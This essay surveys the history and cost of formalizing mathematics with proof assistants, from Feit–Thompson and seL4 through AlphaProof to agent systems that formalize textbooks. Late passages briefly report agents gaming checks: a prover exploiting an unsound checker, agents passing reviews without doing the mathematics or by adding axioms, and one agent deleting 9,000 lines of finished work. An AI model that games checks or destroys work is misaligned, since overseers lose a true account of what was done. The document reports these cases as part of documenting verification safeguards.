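Gonthier then led a team of 15 that formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem, also called the odd order theorem, over six years. Under this theorem, every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means it can be broken down into commutative pieces. Experts had accepted the proof since the 1960s, and the team wanted to find out whether a proof assistant could be used to check whole books of advanced mathematics. In their 2013 paper, they counted about 150,000 lines, of which only about 40,000 corresponded to the two books they were following. Most of the rest was background. They had to correct or rephrase a few arguments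 but found nothing seriously wrong.

Thomas Hales wanted to verify a proof of his own. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on computer checks of more than 23,000 inequalities. The referees eventually gave up on verifying the computer part, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the paper without their complete certification. Hales announced a formal verification project, Flyspeck, in 2003. It took more than a decade and over half a million lines, mostly in the proof assistant HOL Light, and the final paper has 22 authors. Hales and colleagues also reorganized the proof and published a list of corrections to the original, none of which invalidated it. Checking the inequalities formally took about 5,000 processor-hours, which would cost a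 few hundred dollars at typical cloud prices, so the main expense was again people's time.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020 with a public challenge from Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist. Scholze and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed mathematics, which replaces the usual topological spaces with objects that work better in algebra. The theory rested on one very technical theorem. Scholze suspected that only he and Clausen had read the proof carefully, and that referees might not read it carefully either. Johan Commelin led a team of more than ten people who worked in Lean from a blueprint, a detailed plan of the definitions and intermediate results needed for the proof. Within six months they had formalized the intermediate result on which the theorem depended, and they finished in July 2022. Scholze said the work helped him see what made the proof work, and Commelin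 removed its dependence on earlier results by Lawrence Breen and Pierre Deligne.

All four theorems were correct, but they were famous results that experts already believed, so this is weak evidence about mathematics in general. Proofs of less prominent theorems can be wrong. Dierk Schleicher, another essayist in Bayer and colleagues, describes a theorem about repeatedly applied functions that Noel Baker published in 1970. About half a century later, Julien Duval noticed that the proof was wrong. Nobody knows whether Baker's statement is true. Other mathematicians had built on the theorem or copied its method, and some of their results are now open questions again. In the same collection, Leslie Lamport estimates that about a third of refereed mathematics papers have significant errors.

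So errors were probably common enough to be worth catching. But the loss from each one (L in the cost formula) was mostly other mathematicians' time, and little of it fell on the author, who would have had to spend a week a page checking the proof.

### Where an error costs money

Companies that make chips and software bear more of the cost of their own mistakes. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly, and Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, later worked at Intel proving that its chips' arithmetic was correct.

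Most proof assistants came out of computer science for this reason. All the systems that Barendregt and Wiedijk surveyed, except Automath and Mizar, were meant mainly for verifying computer systems. Researchers in the field could be scornful of anyone who used the tools for pure mathematics. In *What is the point of formalising mathematics?* (2022), Paulson regrets that he shared this view and sometimes steered students away from the subject.

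Formal verification was usually too expensive even for software. The clearest figures come from seL4, an operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia verified in Isabelle in 2009. (This kind of kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) The team wrote a formal specification of how seL4 should behave and proved that its C code always follows it, assuming that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code work correctly.

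seL4's C code was about 8,700 lines long and the proof about 200,000, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing seL4 took a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20, although nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. Testing had found 16 bugs before the proof began, and the proof found another 144. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof cost $4 million, or about $28,000 for each of those 144 bugs. Few bugs in an office program or a game cause that much damage, and the maker can usually release a fix.

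For an aircraft or a military system the comparison is different, because the customer already pays for intensive testing, reviews and documentation. The seL4 team later put its full cost at under $400 per line of code, against about $1,000 for conventional high-assurance software. For such a customer, the machine-checked version was therefore cheaper and gave a stronger guarantee, but for everyone else it was still several times too expensive. The other well-known examples of verified software, such as the CompCert compiler, which Xavier Leroy began in 2005, also came from areas where a hidden error could be dangerous. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) lists CompCert among ongoing verification projects.

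### Sharing the prerequisites

Formalizing mathematics began to take less work when people stopped redoing the same background. Much effort had been wasted this way, as with the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Jeremy Avigad and three colleagues formalized it in Isabelle in 2004, choosing a proof that avoids complex analysis because Isabelle had no library for that subject. Harrison formalized the standard proof in 2009 in HOL Light, which did have such a library. Mario Carneiro formalized the theorem again in Metamath in 2016. Each system had its own foundations and conventions, so nobody could easily move a proof between them. Carneiro used a program to convert his proof to Lean in 2020, but the result was tens of thousands of lines that no human could follow.

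Mathlib began in 2017, when Lean's developers moved most of the mathematics out of the core system into a separate library. At first it contained little more than groups, rings, topological spaces and the rational numbers. It has one definition of each concept, which every later theorem must use, and maintainers review each contribution before it goes in. These rules are a large part of why many contributors could build one coherent library, which the QED project had failed to do. Contributors also try to prove results in their most general form. For example, they developed calculus for functions of several variables first and derived the one-variable version from it. This takes more work at the start but saves work for everyone afterwards, much like the gauges at the American armouries.

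About 110,000 of the 150,000 lines in the Feit–Thompson proof covered material outside the two books. If a library had already contained that material, the team would have had to write about 73% less. No library had everything, so each project both drew on Mathlib and added to it.

In 2018 Buzzard, Commelin and Patrick Massot set out to define perfectoid spaces in Lean. Scholze was about to receive the Fields Medal for his work on these spaces. A mathematician can write "let X be a perfectoid space" in one line, but the Lean definition took eight months and 16,000 lines. The only example they constructed was the empty space. Buzzard says the project was partly a publicity stunt to make mathematicians notice proof assistants, and it seems to have worked. The project also left Mathlib with most of the contents of a standard treatise on general topology.

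By 2021 Mathlib had over 200 contributors, many of them students, and by 2023 it had about a million lines, roughly half its 2026 size. Coverage was uneven because people formalized what interested them. Buzzard judged that Mathlib had reached master's level in number theory and commutative algebra, but had not quite reached the end of an undergraduate degree in complex analysis, differential geometry and representation theory. One surprising gap was the finiteness of the class group, a standard undergraduate theorem in number theory. Nobody had formalized it in any proof assistant until 2021, although Gauss knew special cases of it around 1800.

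Mathlib still lacked so much of the mathematics used in current research that formalizing a major modern proof required a large grant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, found an error in it and published a corrected version in 1995. In 2024 a British research council began funding Buzzard, with about £934,000 over five years, to formalize a reduction of the theorem to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s. The plan left those older results for later because formalizing them too would have been too much work. The grant came to about £187,000 a year for part of one proof. It was only about two years old when Anthropic's AI, Claude, formalized the whole theorem in 2026.

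## 2018 to 2025: language models learn to translate, and computing power buys proofs

Formal proof would stay expensive as long as people had to write it, which took about a week a page. Machine translation between human languages improved quickly in the 2010s because programs could train on millions of sentences that people had already translated, but hardly any mathematics existed in both ordinary and formal versions. In 2018 Qingxiang Wang, Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban created such pairs with Mizar's software, which can turn formal statements into stilted English. They then trained a neural network to translate the English back into formal statements. The network did fairly well on this generated English, which is unlike the way mathematicians write.

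### Szegedy's proposal

In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way for models to learn from real mathematical writing. Adam Marblestone summarizes the plan in the magazine Asterisk. One model translates English into formal code, and a proof assistant checks the code. Another model translates the code back into English, and the result has to match the original. Translations that pass both checks become training data for a model that writes new proofs, which the proof assistant can also check.

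Translating back is meant to catch unfaithful statements. In the earlier example about odd primes, an accurate translation back into English would include the stray hypothesis that the prime equals 4, which would reveal the mismatch. But the check depends on how accurately the model translates the code. If the model writes what mathematicians usually mean instead of what the code means, it could restore an assumption that the formal version had lost. The two English texts would then match, and the check would miss the error.

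### Translating contest problems

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether existing language models could translate into Isabelle without special training. The main model was Codex, which OpenAI had built to write code. The paper estimated that Isabelle made up less than 0.18% of Codex's training text.

The prompt contained about ten problems with their Isabelle versions, followed by a new problem to translate. Because a theorem must state a claim, Wu and colleagues added the answer to each contest question. In one problem, girls line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the task is to find how many would be left over in rows of four. Adding the answer, 3, turns this into the theorem that if n leaves remainder 7 on division by 8, then n leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Codex and the largest version of Google's PaLM both translated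 it perfectly.

Wu and colleagues then checked 150 randomly chosen translations by hand and found that 38 (25.3%) were completely correct. The most common fault, in 46 cases, was failing to match a phrase to the right formal definition. For example, one problem mentioned a linear function, in the school sense of a function whose graph is a straight line. Codex wrote `linear f`, as if Isabelle already had a definition with that name and meaning. When the prompt included an example about a line, Codex translated the problem correctly.

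Isabelle detected few of these mistakes. When Codex translated 3,908 problems of the same kind, 3,363 (86%) of the translations were valid Isabelle. If the hand-checked sample is representative, about 70% of the valid statements were unfaithful or otherwise flawed.

Codex did better at translating formal statements into English. It got 29 of 38 (76%) more or less right, although the standard was looser because a human reader can supply missing context. In one failure, it stated the central limit theorem without the assumption that the random variables all have the same distribution. In Szegedy's scheme, that mistake would have cast doubt on a correct formal statement.

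The flawed translations were still useful. Wu and colleagues gave all 3,363 statements to a prover, a model that searches for formal proofs, and it proved 782 of them. They trained the prover on those proofs and tried again, which brought the number to 1,011. They then trained it on the larger set. They tested it on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly high-school contest problems that people had formalized by hand. On the half reserved for testing, the prover's success rate rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after one round of training and 35.2% after two. All the experiments took a total of about 780 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

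Marblestone points out that a prover can learn from a mistranslated problem, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof. If the mistake makes the statement false, the prover normally finds no proof and the statement drops out of the training data. A faithful translation therefore matters much less for a practice problem than for the main statement of a published result.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

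Codex had translated only statements. Later in 2022, *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, by Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, used language models to translate proofs as well. The method has three stages. One of the paper's examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a.

The draft is an ordinary proof written by a person or a language model. In this example, it starts with (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0, which is true because a square is never negative. Expanding the square and multiplying by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0. Since 25/28 is less than 1, 28a² − 10a + 1 is also at least 0, which is the claim.

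Codex then turns the draft into a sketch that states each step in Isabelle but leaves a gap for its proof. In the last stage, conventional software tries to fill the gaps. Jiang and colleagues used 11 standard tactics and Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes a claim to several automatic provers. This resembles de Prony's division of labour, in which a skilled worker laid out the sheet and low-paid workers did the routine steps.

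Without sketches, the conventional software proved 20.9% of the miniF2F test problems. With up to 100 sketches per problem, it proved 39.3% when people had written the drafts and 38.9% when a language model had. A draft can contain mistakes and still be useful if it suggests steps small enough for the software to prove, because Isabelle rejects any formal proof with a mistake in it.

### AlphaProof

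AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, put much of Szegedy's plan into practice on a far larger scale. It began with about a million problems in ordinary language, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions. A Gemini model with extra training for the task translated them into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this produced about 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem.

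AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement. Trying to disprove statements is useful because a mistranslation can easily make a true one false. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open system built on the same design and explains how the search works. Given the current goal, the model suggests several tactics. Lean runs them and discards any that are invalid. A valid tactic either finishes the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. For example, a proof by induction splits into a first case and a step from each case to the next, which the program can work on separately. The model also estimates how much work remains on each branch, and the search concentrates on the promising ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

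AlphaProof trained on the proofs that Lean verified, which made the model more likely to suggest tactics that had worked. It could then prove harder statements, and those proofs became training data too. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts instead of from human examples. Kripner and Straka's version spends less time on statements that it always proves or has never proved, because it learns most from those it proves only some of the time.

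This kind of training depends on a reliable check. In an early version of Kripner and Straka's system, the program that ran the tactics did not send each step to Lean's kernel, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs from the prover. A system that trains on whatever passes the check will get better at exploiting such gaps, so Kripner and Straka now verify every final proof separately in Lean.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof trained further on variants of that one problem. Rute (2024), on Lean's discussion forum, relayed examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. It trained on the proofs it found and kept returning to the original problem.

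DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. One problem took minutes and others took up to three days, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Machine translation was good enough for practice problems, but people translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, since a mistranslation would have made the result meaningless.

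Kripner and Straka list the computing that DeepMind later reported for AlphaProof. A TPU-day is one chip running for one day.

| Stage | Computing |
|---|---|
| Translating the practice problems | 100,000 TPU-days |
| Training on them | 80,000 TPU-days |
| Training on variants, for each test problem | 500 TPU-days |

Translation took more computing than the main training did. At an assumed price of $1 per TPU-hour, translation and training had a one-time cost of about $4.3 million, and the variants cost another $12,000 per problem. At $200 an hour, $12,000 would pay for 60 hours of an expert's time, so AlphaProof was far too expensive to replace anyone who could solve such problems.

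Later projects have trained provers with much less computing. Kripner and Straka used about 63,000 times less than AlphaProof and proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 tries at each, a modest score. Their total leaves out the work of producing the roughly 97,000 formal statements they trained on, which came from a public collection. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) gives a fuller account of the cost of producing training data. A language model generated the data in about 20 days on 48 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Renting the chips would have cost $122,000 to $146,000, including the time spent on failed attempts.

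### How spending becomes proofs

Money can buy more training, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed, or it can buy more attempts. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to an invented case in which each attempt costs $0.50.

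| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a proof from 10 attempts ($5) | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Chance of a proof from 100 attempts ($50) | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Cost of enough attempts for a 95% chance | $149.50 | $14.50 |
| Average cost of a success | $50 | $5 |

The last row is c/p from the cost formula, which assumes that attempts run one at a time and stop when one succeeds. Someone who runs all 100 at once to save time can't stop early, and at p = 0.01 pays about $79 per success. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 saves as much as cutting the price of an attempt by 90%, so training on variants, though expensive, can pay for itself on a hard problem.

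Paying for many proof attempts makes sense only because Lean can identify the correct ones at almost no cost. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) describes a test with 64 attempts at each of 5,700 problems, or 364,800 in all. Generating the attempts took four or five days of GPU time. Checking them took about a second each, or about four days in total, on ordinary processors, which are much cheaper than GPUs. The low cost of checking is a large part of why checkable tasks are among the first that companies automate.

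Real attempts do worse than the formula predicts if p is only an average. Suppose that p is 0.1 for half the problems in a set and 0 for the other half. The average is 0.05, and the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each problem would solve 99.4% of the set. In fact they would solve half. Benchmarks avoid this error by estimating the chance separately for each problem. If c of n recorded attempts are correct, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one correct attempt is

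1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one correct attempt in 32, a selection of eight has a 25% chance of including it. The benchmark score is the average of these chances over all the problems.

Attempts at the same problem aren't independent either. They come from the same model and usually the same prompt, so they tend to share a misunderstanding or a bad strategy, and if one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. In an extreme case, from *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026), two versions of the specialized prover Goedel solved no more problems with 32 attempts than with one. Klingner and colleagues suspect that the setting that varies a model's answers had not taken effect, so the 32 answers were probably nearly the same.

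For some problems p is 0, so more attempts won't produce a proof. A mistranslated statement may be false, in which case a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof. The proof may also need a definition or an idea that the model never produces, or it may be longer than the model's output limit. A corrected statement, a larger library or a better model might help.

### When to stop trying

Since a run of failures is evidence that p is low, a program can use it to decide when to give up. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built a system that does this. Like *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, it starts with an ordinary proof, splits it into smaller claims and tries to prove each one. After every failure from the second on, it either tries the same claim again or throws away the whole plan and starts a new one. It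 tries again if

q − λc > 0

Here q is the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds, c is its estimated cost, and λ is a number the user chooses. The rule is equivalent to continuing while c/q, the expected cost of a success, is less than 1/λ, the most the user will pay per expected success. If the user's limit is $50 and each attempt costs $0.50, another attempt is worth buying when q is 2%, because the expected cost of a success is $25. If q falls to 0.5%, the expected cost is $100 and the system should stop.

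The estimate of c is the average cost of the earlier attempts. A simple statistical model estimates q from the number of failures so far, how similar the failed proofs are to one another, and how varied Lean's error messages are. Repeated occurrences of the same error suggest that the prover is stuck. Failed proofs that have little in common may mean that it has no clear approach.

The rule used 28.9% less computing on average than a fixed number of tries per claim, for the same success rate. At one setting, it used 28.4% less while the success rate fell from 44.0% to 43.6%. Counting failures alone would have saved 13.1%. When given the true difficulty of each claim, the same method saved 62%, so better predictions of difficulty would save much more computing.

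The test covered only 43 problems, all of which a larger prover had reportedly solved. Early stopping would probably save more on a set that included impossible problems, because a fixed policy uses its full allowance on each of them.

### What a proof costs on benchmarks

Published prices for proofs vary widely and don't all measure the same thing. *Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates the cost of running three systems on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 cost about $18.30 per problem for 1,024 attempts, and Seed-Prover 1.5 cost about $169. Hilbert's figure of about $39 covers its use of Google's Gemini but not the text it generated on local hardware.

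DeepSeek's system has the lowest figure, but that figure averages spending over all of PutnamBench's roughly 660 problems, and the system solved only 47. Each solution therefore cost about $257. The figure for Hilbert covers only the problems it solved. *h1* reports both the cost of successful runs and the average spending with failures included. A buyer needs the number that includes failures, because nobody knows beforehand which runs will succeed.

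The price of a proof also depends on how hard the problem is. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues cite a system that solved every problem on the 2025 Putnam at about $50 each. High-school contest problems are much cheaper to solve. On miniF2F, a benchmark made up mostly of such problems, 35.2% was a record in 2022. Kripner and Straka note that Seed-Prover reached 99.6% in 2025, and the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the best systems.

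By June 2026, ordinary commercial models could do nearly as well without special training in Lean. Klingner and colleagues compared 14 models, most of them general-purpose, on 50 problems from miniF2F. Every model got the same short prompt and, if its proof failed, could try again using Lean's error messages, for up to 32 rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the problems. Across all the models, this method solved 7.7 percentage points more of the problems than 32 separate attempts did, so the error messages seem to help, although the researchers ran it only once per model.

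The most expensive models cost up to 7.5 cents per attempt on average. Klingner and colleagues report that the cheapest good ones, Nemotron 3 Super and GPT-OSS 120B, cost under one cent per correct proof in their summary, but around one cent per attempt in their results. A correct proof can't cost less than an attempt on average, so about a cent is the safer figure. An expert paid $200 an hour earns a cent in less than a fifth of a second.

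That is the price of proving a statement that somebody has already formalized, in a part of mathematics that Lean's library covers well. Klingner and colleagues also tested the models on 50 problems from miniCTX, a benchmark in which each problem depends on definitions and smaller results supplied with it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest when the models were given error messages, at 86%. In the tests that used separate attempts, the specialized provers scored more than 20 percentage points below the weakest general model.

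Research mathematics is harder still, because the system often has to supply definitions as well as translate statements. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that good translation scores can exaggerate how reliable the whole process is. It cites a benchmark of research-level theorems on which models did far worse, and evidence that even human experts often misjudge whether a formal statement matches the original. From late 2025, developers tried to overcome these limits with agents that could look up definitions, write missing ones and work through whole textbooks and papers.

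## November 2025 to autumn 2026: agents formalize textbooks and research papers

Before late 2025, language models mostly proved one statement at a time, using existing definitions. People then began to formalize whole books with agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a file editor, a search program and a proof checker. An agent can write a definition, correct it after reading the checker's error message, and go on to a theorem that uses it.

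### One agent and a topology textbook

Josef Urban, one of the researchers who trained a network on English generated from Mizar in 2018, started such a project in November 2025. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes an agent working through 241 pages of James Munkres's *Topology*, a standard undergraduate textbook. The agent wrote for Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant, so the model can have seen few examples of its code.

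Urban wrote a file of working rules, and a short script monitored the agent's screen. Whenever the screen had not changed for 60 seconds, the script typed the same request to read the rules and keep working. Urban estimates that this happened 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. One rule forbids throwing away finished work, because the agent had once deleted 9,000 lines, more than a day's output. Between 22 December and 4 January the agent, running mostly on ChatGPT 5.2, wrote about 130,000 lines. They cost about $100, half of one month's $200 subscription.

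Some of those lines were wasted. The Tietze extension theorem is about extending a continuous function from part of a space to the whole space. Munkres's proof adds up infinitely many corrections and relies on facts about convergence whose definitions come eight sections later. The agent tried to keep to the book's order and wrote out twelve of the corrections one at a time, which produced about 6,000 lines that were of no use to the final proof. After almost four hours, it moved the definitions earlier and built the missing theory. The finished proof has 10,369 lines.

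Urban was also on a team that repeated the experiment in Isabelle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents needed 24 working days in March and April 2026 and wrote 85,472 lines. The Isabelle version has no gaps, unlike the Megalodon version, which still had significant ones. The agent first wrote each proof as an outline with a `sorry` at every step. Sledgehammer then filled in the steps, as in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, and the agent split any step that was too hard for Sledgehammer. The main proof of Tietze's theorem takes 324 lines in Isabelle, plus about 3,300 lines of supporting material.

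Line counts are therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains. Another theorem in the book, on when a space has a notion of distance, took 2,174 lines in Megalodon and 1,196 in the new Isabelle version. Dominic Mulligan and Lawrence Paulson needed 275 lines, using definitions already in Isabelle's library.

Neither project ran entirely by itself. In the second half of the Isabelle project, a script sent the agent 635 messages and a person sent it 129. Of the person's messages, 59 were corrections, such as "please stop jumping around looking for low hanging fruit".

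### Why many short-lived agents do better than one

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's conversation gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out something the agent needs later. Urban's agent session twice grew too large to continue. He got it going again by restoring a much smaller copy from 18 December, so the agent had no memory of its later work. *Beyond the Library*, whose cost estimates for contest problems appeared earlier, reports that failed proofs and error messages fill up a single agent's conversation and that its reasoning over long tasks gets worse.

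Long conversations are also expensive, because the model processes the whole conversation again before each reply. If every turn adds m tokens (a token is the unit of text in which providers price their models, about three quarters of a word), the model reads m tokens on the first turn, 2m on the second and so on. Over T turns it reads

m + 2m + … + Tm = mT(T + 1)/2

so doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the reading. Suppose a job takes 1,000 turns. One agent would read 500,500m tokens. Twenty agents that take 50 turns each would read 25,500m, about a twentieth as much.

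Providers reduce this cost by caching, or storing text the model has already processed and charging about a tenth of the normal price to read it again. Even with caching, at typical prices, the single agent in this example would cost nearly ten times as much as the twenty agents. The real saving is smaller because each new agent must first read its instructions and the relevant files.

Short-lived agents need something outside the conversation to keep track of the work. In *LeanFlow*, Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by formalizing two short papers with and without a queue. The queue gave the agent one theorem at a time, kept a record of failed attempts, and moved on only when Lean accepted the proof. With Kimi-K2.6, the full system finished both papers within a limit of 2,000 model calls, while the versions without a queue ran out. GPT-5.5 finished both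 papers in every version, so better models may depend less on such help. The full system still used the fewest input tokens, or tied for the fewest, on both papers.

### How AutoformBot turns a book into a Lean project

AutoformBot, a system from Meta, divides the work among thousands of agents organized like a software company. Rammal and colleagues used it on 26 textbooks and sets of lecture notes, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model. One of the smaller sources was Richard Stanley's notes on algebraic combinatorics, which include Sperner's theorem. The theorem gives the largest number of subsets one can choose from a set of n things so that none contains another. For three things the answer is three, for example the three subsets with one member each.

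In the first step, extraction, a script goes through the book and lists every definition, lemma and theorem to formalize. Stanley's notes have 39 of these targets in 49 pages.

A planning agent then creates a task for each target and records which tasks depend on which in a dependency graph. In Stanley's notes, for example, Sperner's theorem depends on a result about a linear map between collections of subsets, a lemma that turns this map into a pairing of subsets, and a proposition that draws the conclusion from the pairing. All three depend on a definition of the objects involved. Tasks that don't depend on one another can run at the same time.

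Workers do the formalizing. Each receives a task whose prerequisites are ready and works in a private copy of the project, where it can search Mathlib and test code in Lean. A worker has at most 250 turns. Several workers can attempt the same task at once, and the system keeps the first result that passes every check and cancels the other attempts.

A separate reviewer agent compares the new code with the book. It has instructions to read the book directly and not to rely on the worker's notes. If the code assumes something the book doesn't, the reviewer should reject it unless the worker proves that the assumption follows. A rejection must give the file, the line and a suggested correction.

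Approved changes can still conflict. If one worker renames a definition that another worker's proof uses, the project fails to compile even though each change works by itself. AutoformBot combines a batch of changes and compiles the project once. If that fails, it keeps splitting the batch in half until it finds the faulty change. Finding one faulty change among 16 takes four more compilations.

When a worker fails a task, an agent called the trace analyzer reads the record of the attempt and writes a guide for the next worker. The guide includes code that almost worked, strategies that failed and the correct names of library theorems. Without such guides, new workers tend to try the same thing again.

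After each merge, one agent finds the Lean declaration that corresponds to each affected statement in the book, and three model judges score it from 0 to 5. One judge scores faithfulness, another whether the proof contains real mathematics, and the third the quality of the code. The declaration passes only if every judge gives it at least 3. The judges can search a second dependency graph, computed from the Lean code, to find a `sorry` or an axiom several steps below a theorem that looks complete. To discourage generous marks, the instructions cap the faithfulness score at 2 whenever the judge's reasoning calls a discrepancy "significant" or "notable". When a declaration fails, another agent turns the criticism into small repair tasks, such as one for each `sorry`.

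Some agents satisfied the checks without doing the mathematics, so workers, reviewers and the planner all receive the same list of forbidden shortcuts.

To test the parts of the system, Rammal and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran each version on Stanley's notes. Each version had the same budget of 600 million tokens, weighted by price.

| Version of AutoformBot | Targets completed |
|---|---|
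| Full system | 77% |
| Without continued planning | 64% |
| Without the trace analyzer | 57% |
| Without grading after merges | 51% |

The last two rows differ by only about two of the 39 targets, which could easily be chance. The planner also didn't help at first. The version that made one plan and never revised it was the most efficient until about 100 million tokens, but it later got stuck on hard targets. The choice of model mattered more than any of these parts. In a separate comparison with a budget of 1.2 billion tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the targets and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%.

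The resulting collection, ATLAS, has more than 45,000 Lean declarations in 483,918 lines. AutoformBot formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 targets (71.3%) but did not finish any book. It spent about a week on each book, and the team stopped when further successes became too expensive. Mathematicians who reviewed the formalization of Stanley's notes found most of it solid, but the last two results relied on axioms the agents had added.

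ATLAS isn't yet a unified library like Mathlib, because each book is a separate project with its own conventions. Somebody would have to reconcile the books' definitions before using a theorem from one in a proof in another.

### A $100,000 textbook and the pay of experts

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), from an earlier Meta project, gives the clearest account of what it costs to formalize a textbook. The project formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics by Darij Grinberg, which has more than 500 pages and complete proofs. Mathlib lacked most of its contents. In one week, about 30,000 agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 130,000 lines of code and proved all 340 target statements. The team puts the cost at around $100,000, which is about $200 per page or $300 per target.

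That total is an estimate. The agents read 83 billion tokens, counting repeated reading, and wrote 561 million. At list prices without caching, this would have cost $430,000, with $416,000 for reading and $14,000 for writing. The logs didn't record how much of the reading came from the cache, so the team estimated it from the average conversation length of 54.8 turns. With the formula above and typical cache prices, caching cuts the cost of reading by 79%, to about $86,000, which brings the total to about $100,000.

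Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that this cost is at or below the salaries of a team of human experts, though they don't show how they calculated the salaries. As a rough check, 500 pages at the old estimate of a week per page would take about ten person-years. At $100,000 a year, that comes to $1 million, ten times the cost of the agents. People probably work faster now, with Mathlib and better tactics, but at the same pay they would have to finish a page in four hours to match the agents' $200 a page. The comparison leaves out the work of the researchers who built the system, restarted it and spot-checked the statements, so it somewhat understates the cost of using the agents.

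The run was also inefficient. About half of the tokens read went to agents that were cut off when the researchers restarted the system to fix technical problems. Fewer than one agent in eight got a change into the project. Some ignored their instructions and tried to prove results that the book only mentions, including a formula for counting domino tilings that needs its own theory. Different agents defined the same kind of partition three times, and another agent later wrote a common version to replace them. Gloeckle and colleagues think better organization could cut the cost by a factor of three to ten with the same models.

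They estimate that stating most modern research theorems would require formalizing between 1,000 and 10,000 textbooks. At $100,000 each, that would cost $100 million to $1 billion, or $10 million to $100 million with a tenfold saving. The lowest of these figures is less than the $14 million that Wiedijk's method gave for formalizing a library of 12 undergraduate textbooks by hand.

Rammal and colleagues give no dollar total for ATLAS, but it can be estimated from the 183 billion tokens they report, a total that counts each cached token as a tenth of an ordinary input token and each output token as five. At $5 per million, the input price used in the Grinberg estimate, ATLAS cost about $916,000, or $320 for each statement formalized. The 26 sources have about 4,100 pages, so the cost per page is about $220. The two Meta projects therefore cost about the same per page, although AutoformBot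 left more than a quarter of its targets unfinished.

### Research papers

A research paper is much shorter than a textbook, but it assumes more background knowledge. *Beyond the Library* describes Theo, a system that starts by listing the concepts a paper uses that are missing from Mathlib. After defining a concept in Lean, Theo tests the definition by trying to prove familiar facts about it. For example, if a definition of distance mistakenly allowed negative values, Theo would fail to prove that distances are never negative. Theo then proves the main theorem assuming the supporting lemmas are true, and proves the lemmas afterwards. This order avoids spending money on proving a lemma that turns out to be too weak to support the theorem.

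Theo can accept as axioms the results a paper cites from earlier work, much as a referee doesn't recheck every reference. The team used it on the main theorems of seven papers, five from a leading conference in theoretical computer science and two manuscripts from OpenAI.

| Subject of the paper | Cost at list prices | Axioms added |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle double covers of graphs | $438 | 3 |
| Fractional and integral covers | $688 | 1 |
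| Choosing a location by medians | $1,240 | 0 |
| Communication complexity | $1,697 | 0 |
| Unit distances in the plane | $2,481 | 2 |
| Reconstructing data from damaged copies | $2,609 | 2 |
| Learning a mixture of two Gaussians | $4,527 | 3 |

The average is $1,954, which would pay for about ten hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour. These prices don't cover complete papers. For the most expensive paper, Theo formalized the theorems that make learning possible but not the learning algorithm, which was the paper's main contribution. The prices also leave out the cost of the experts who checked the statements and, in at least one case, worked with the system as it ran.

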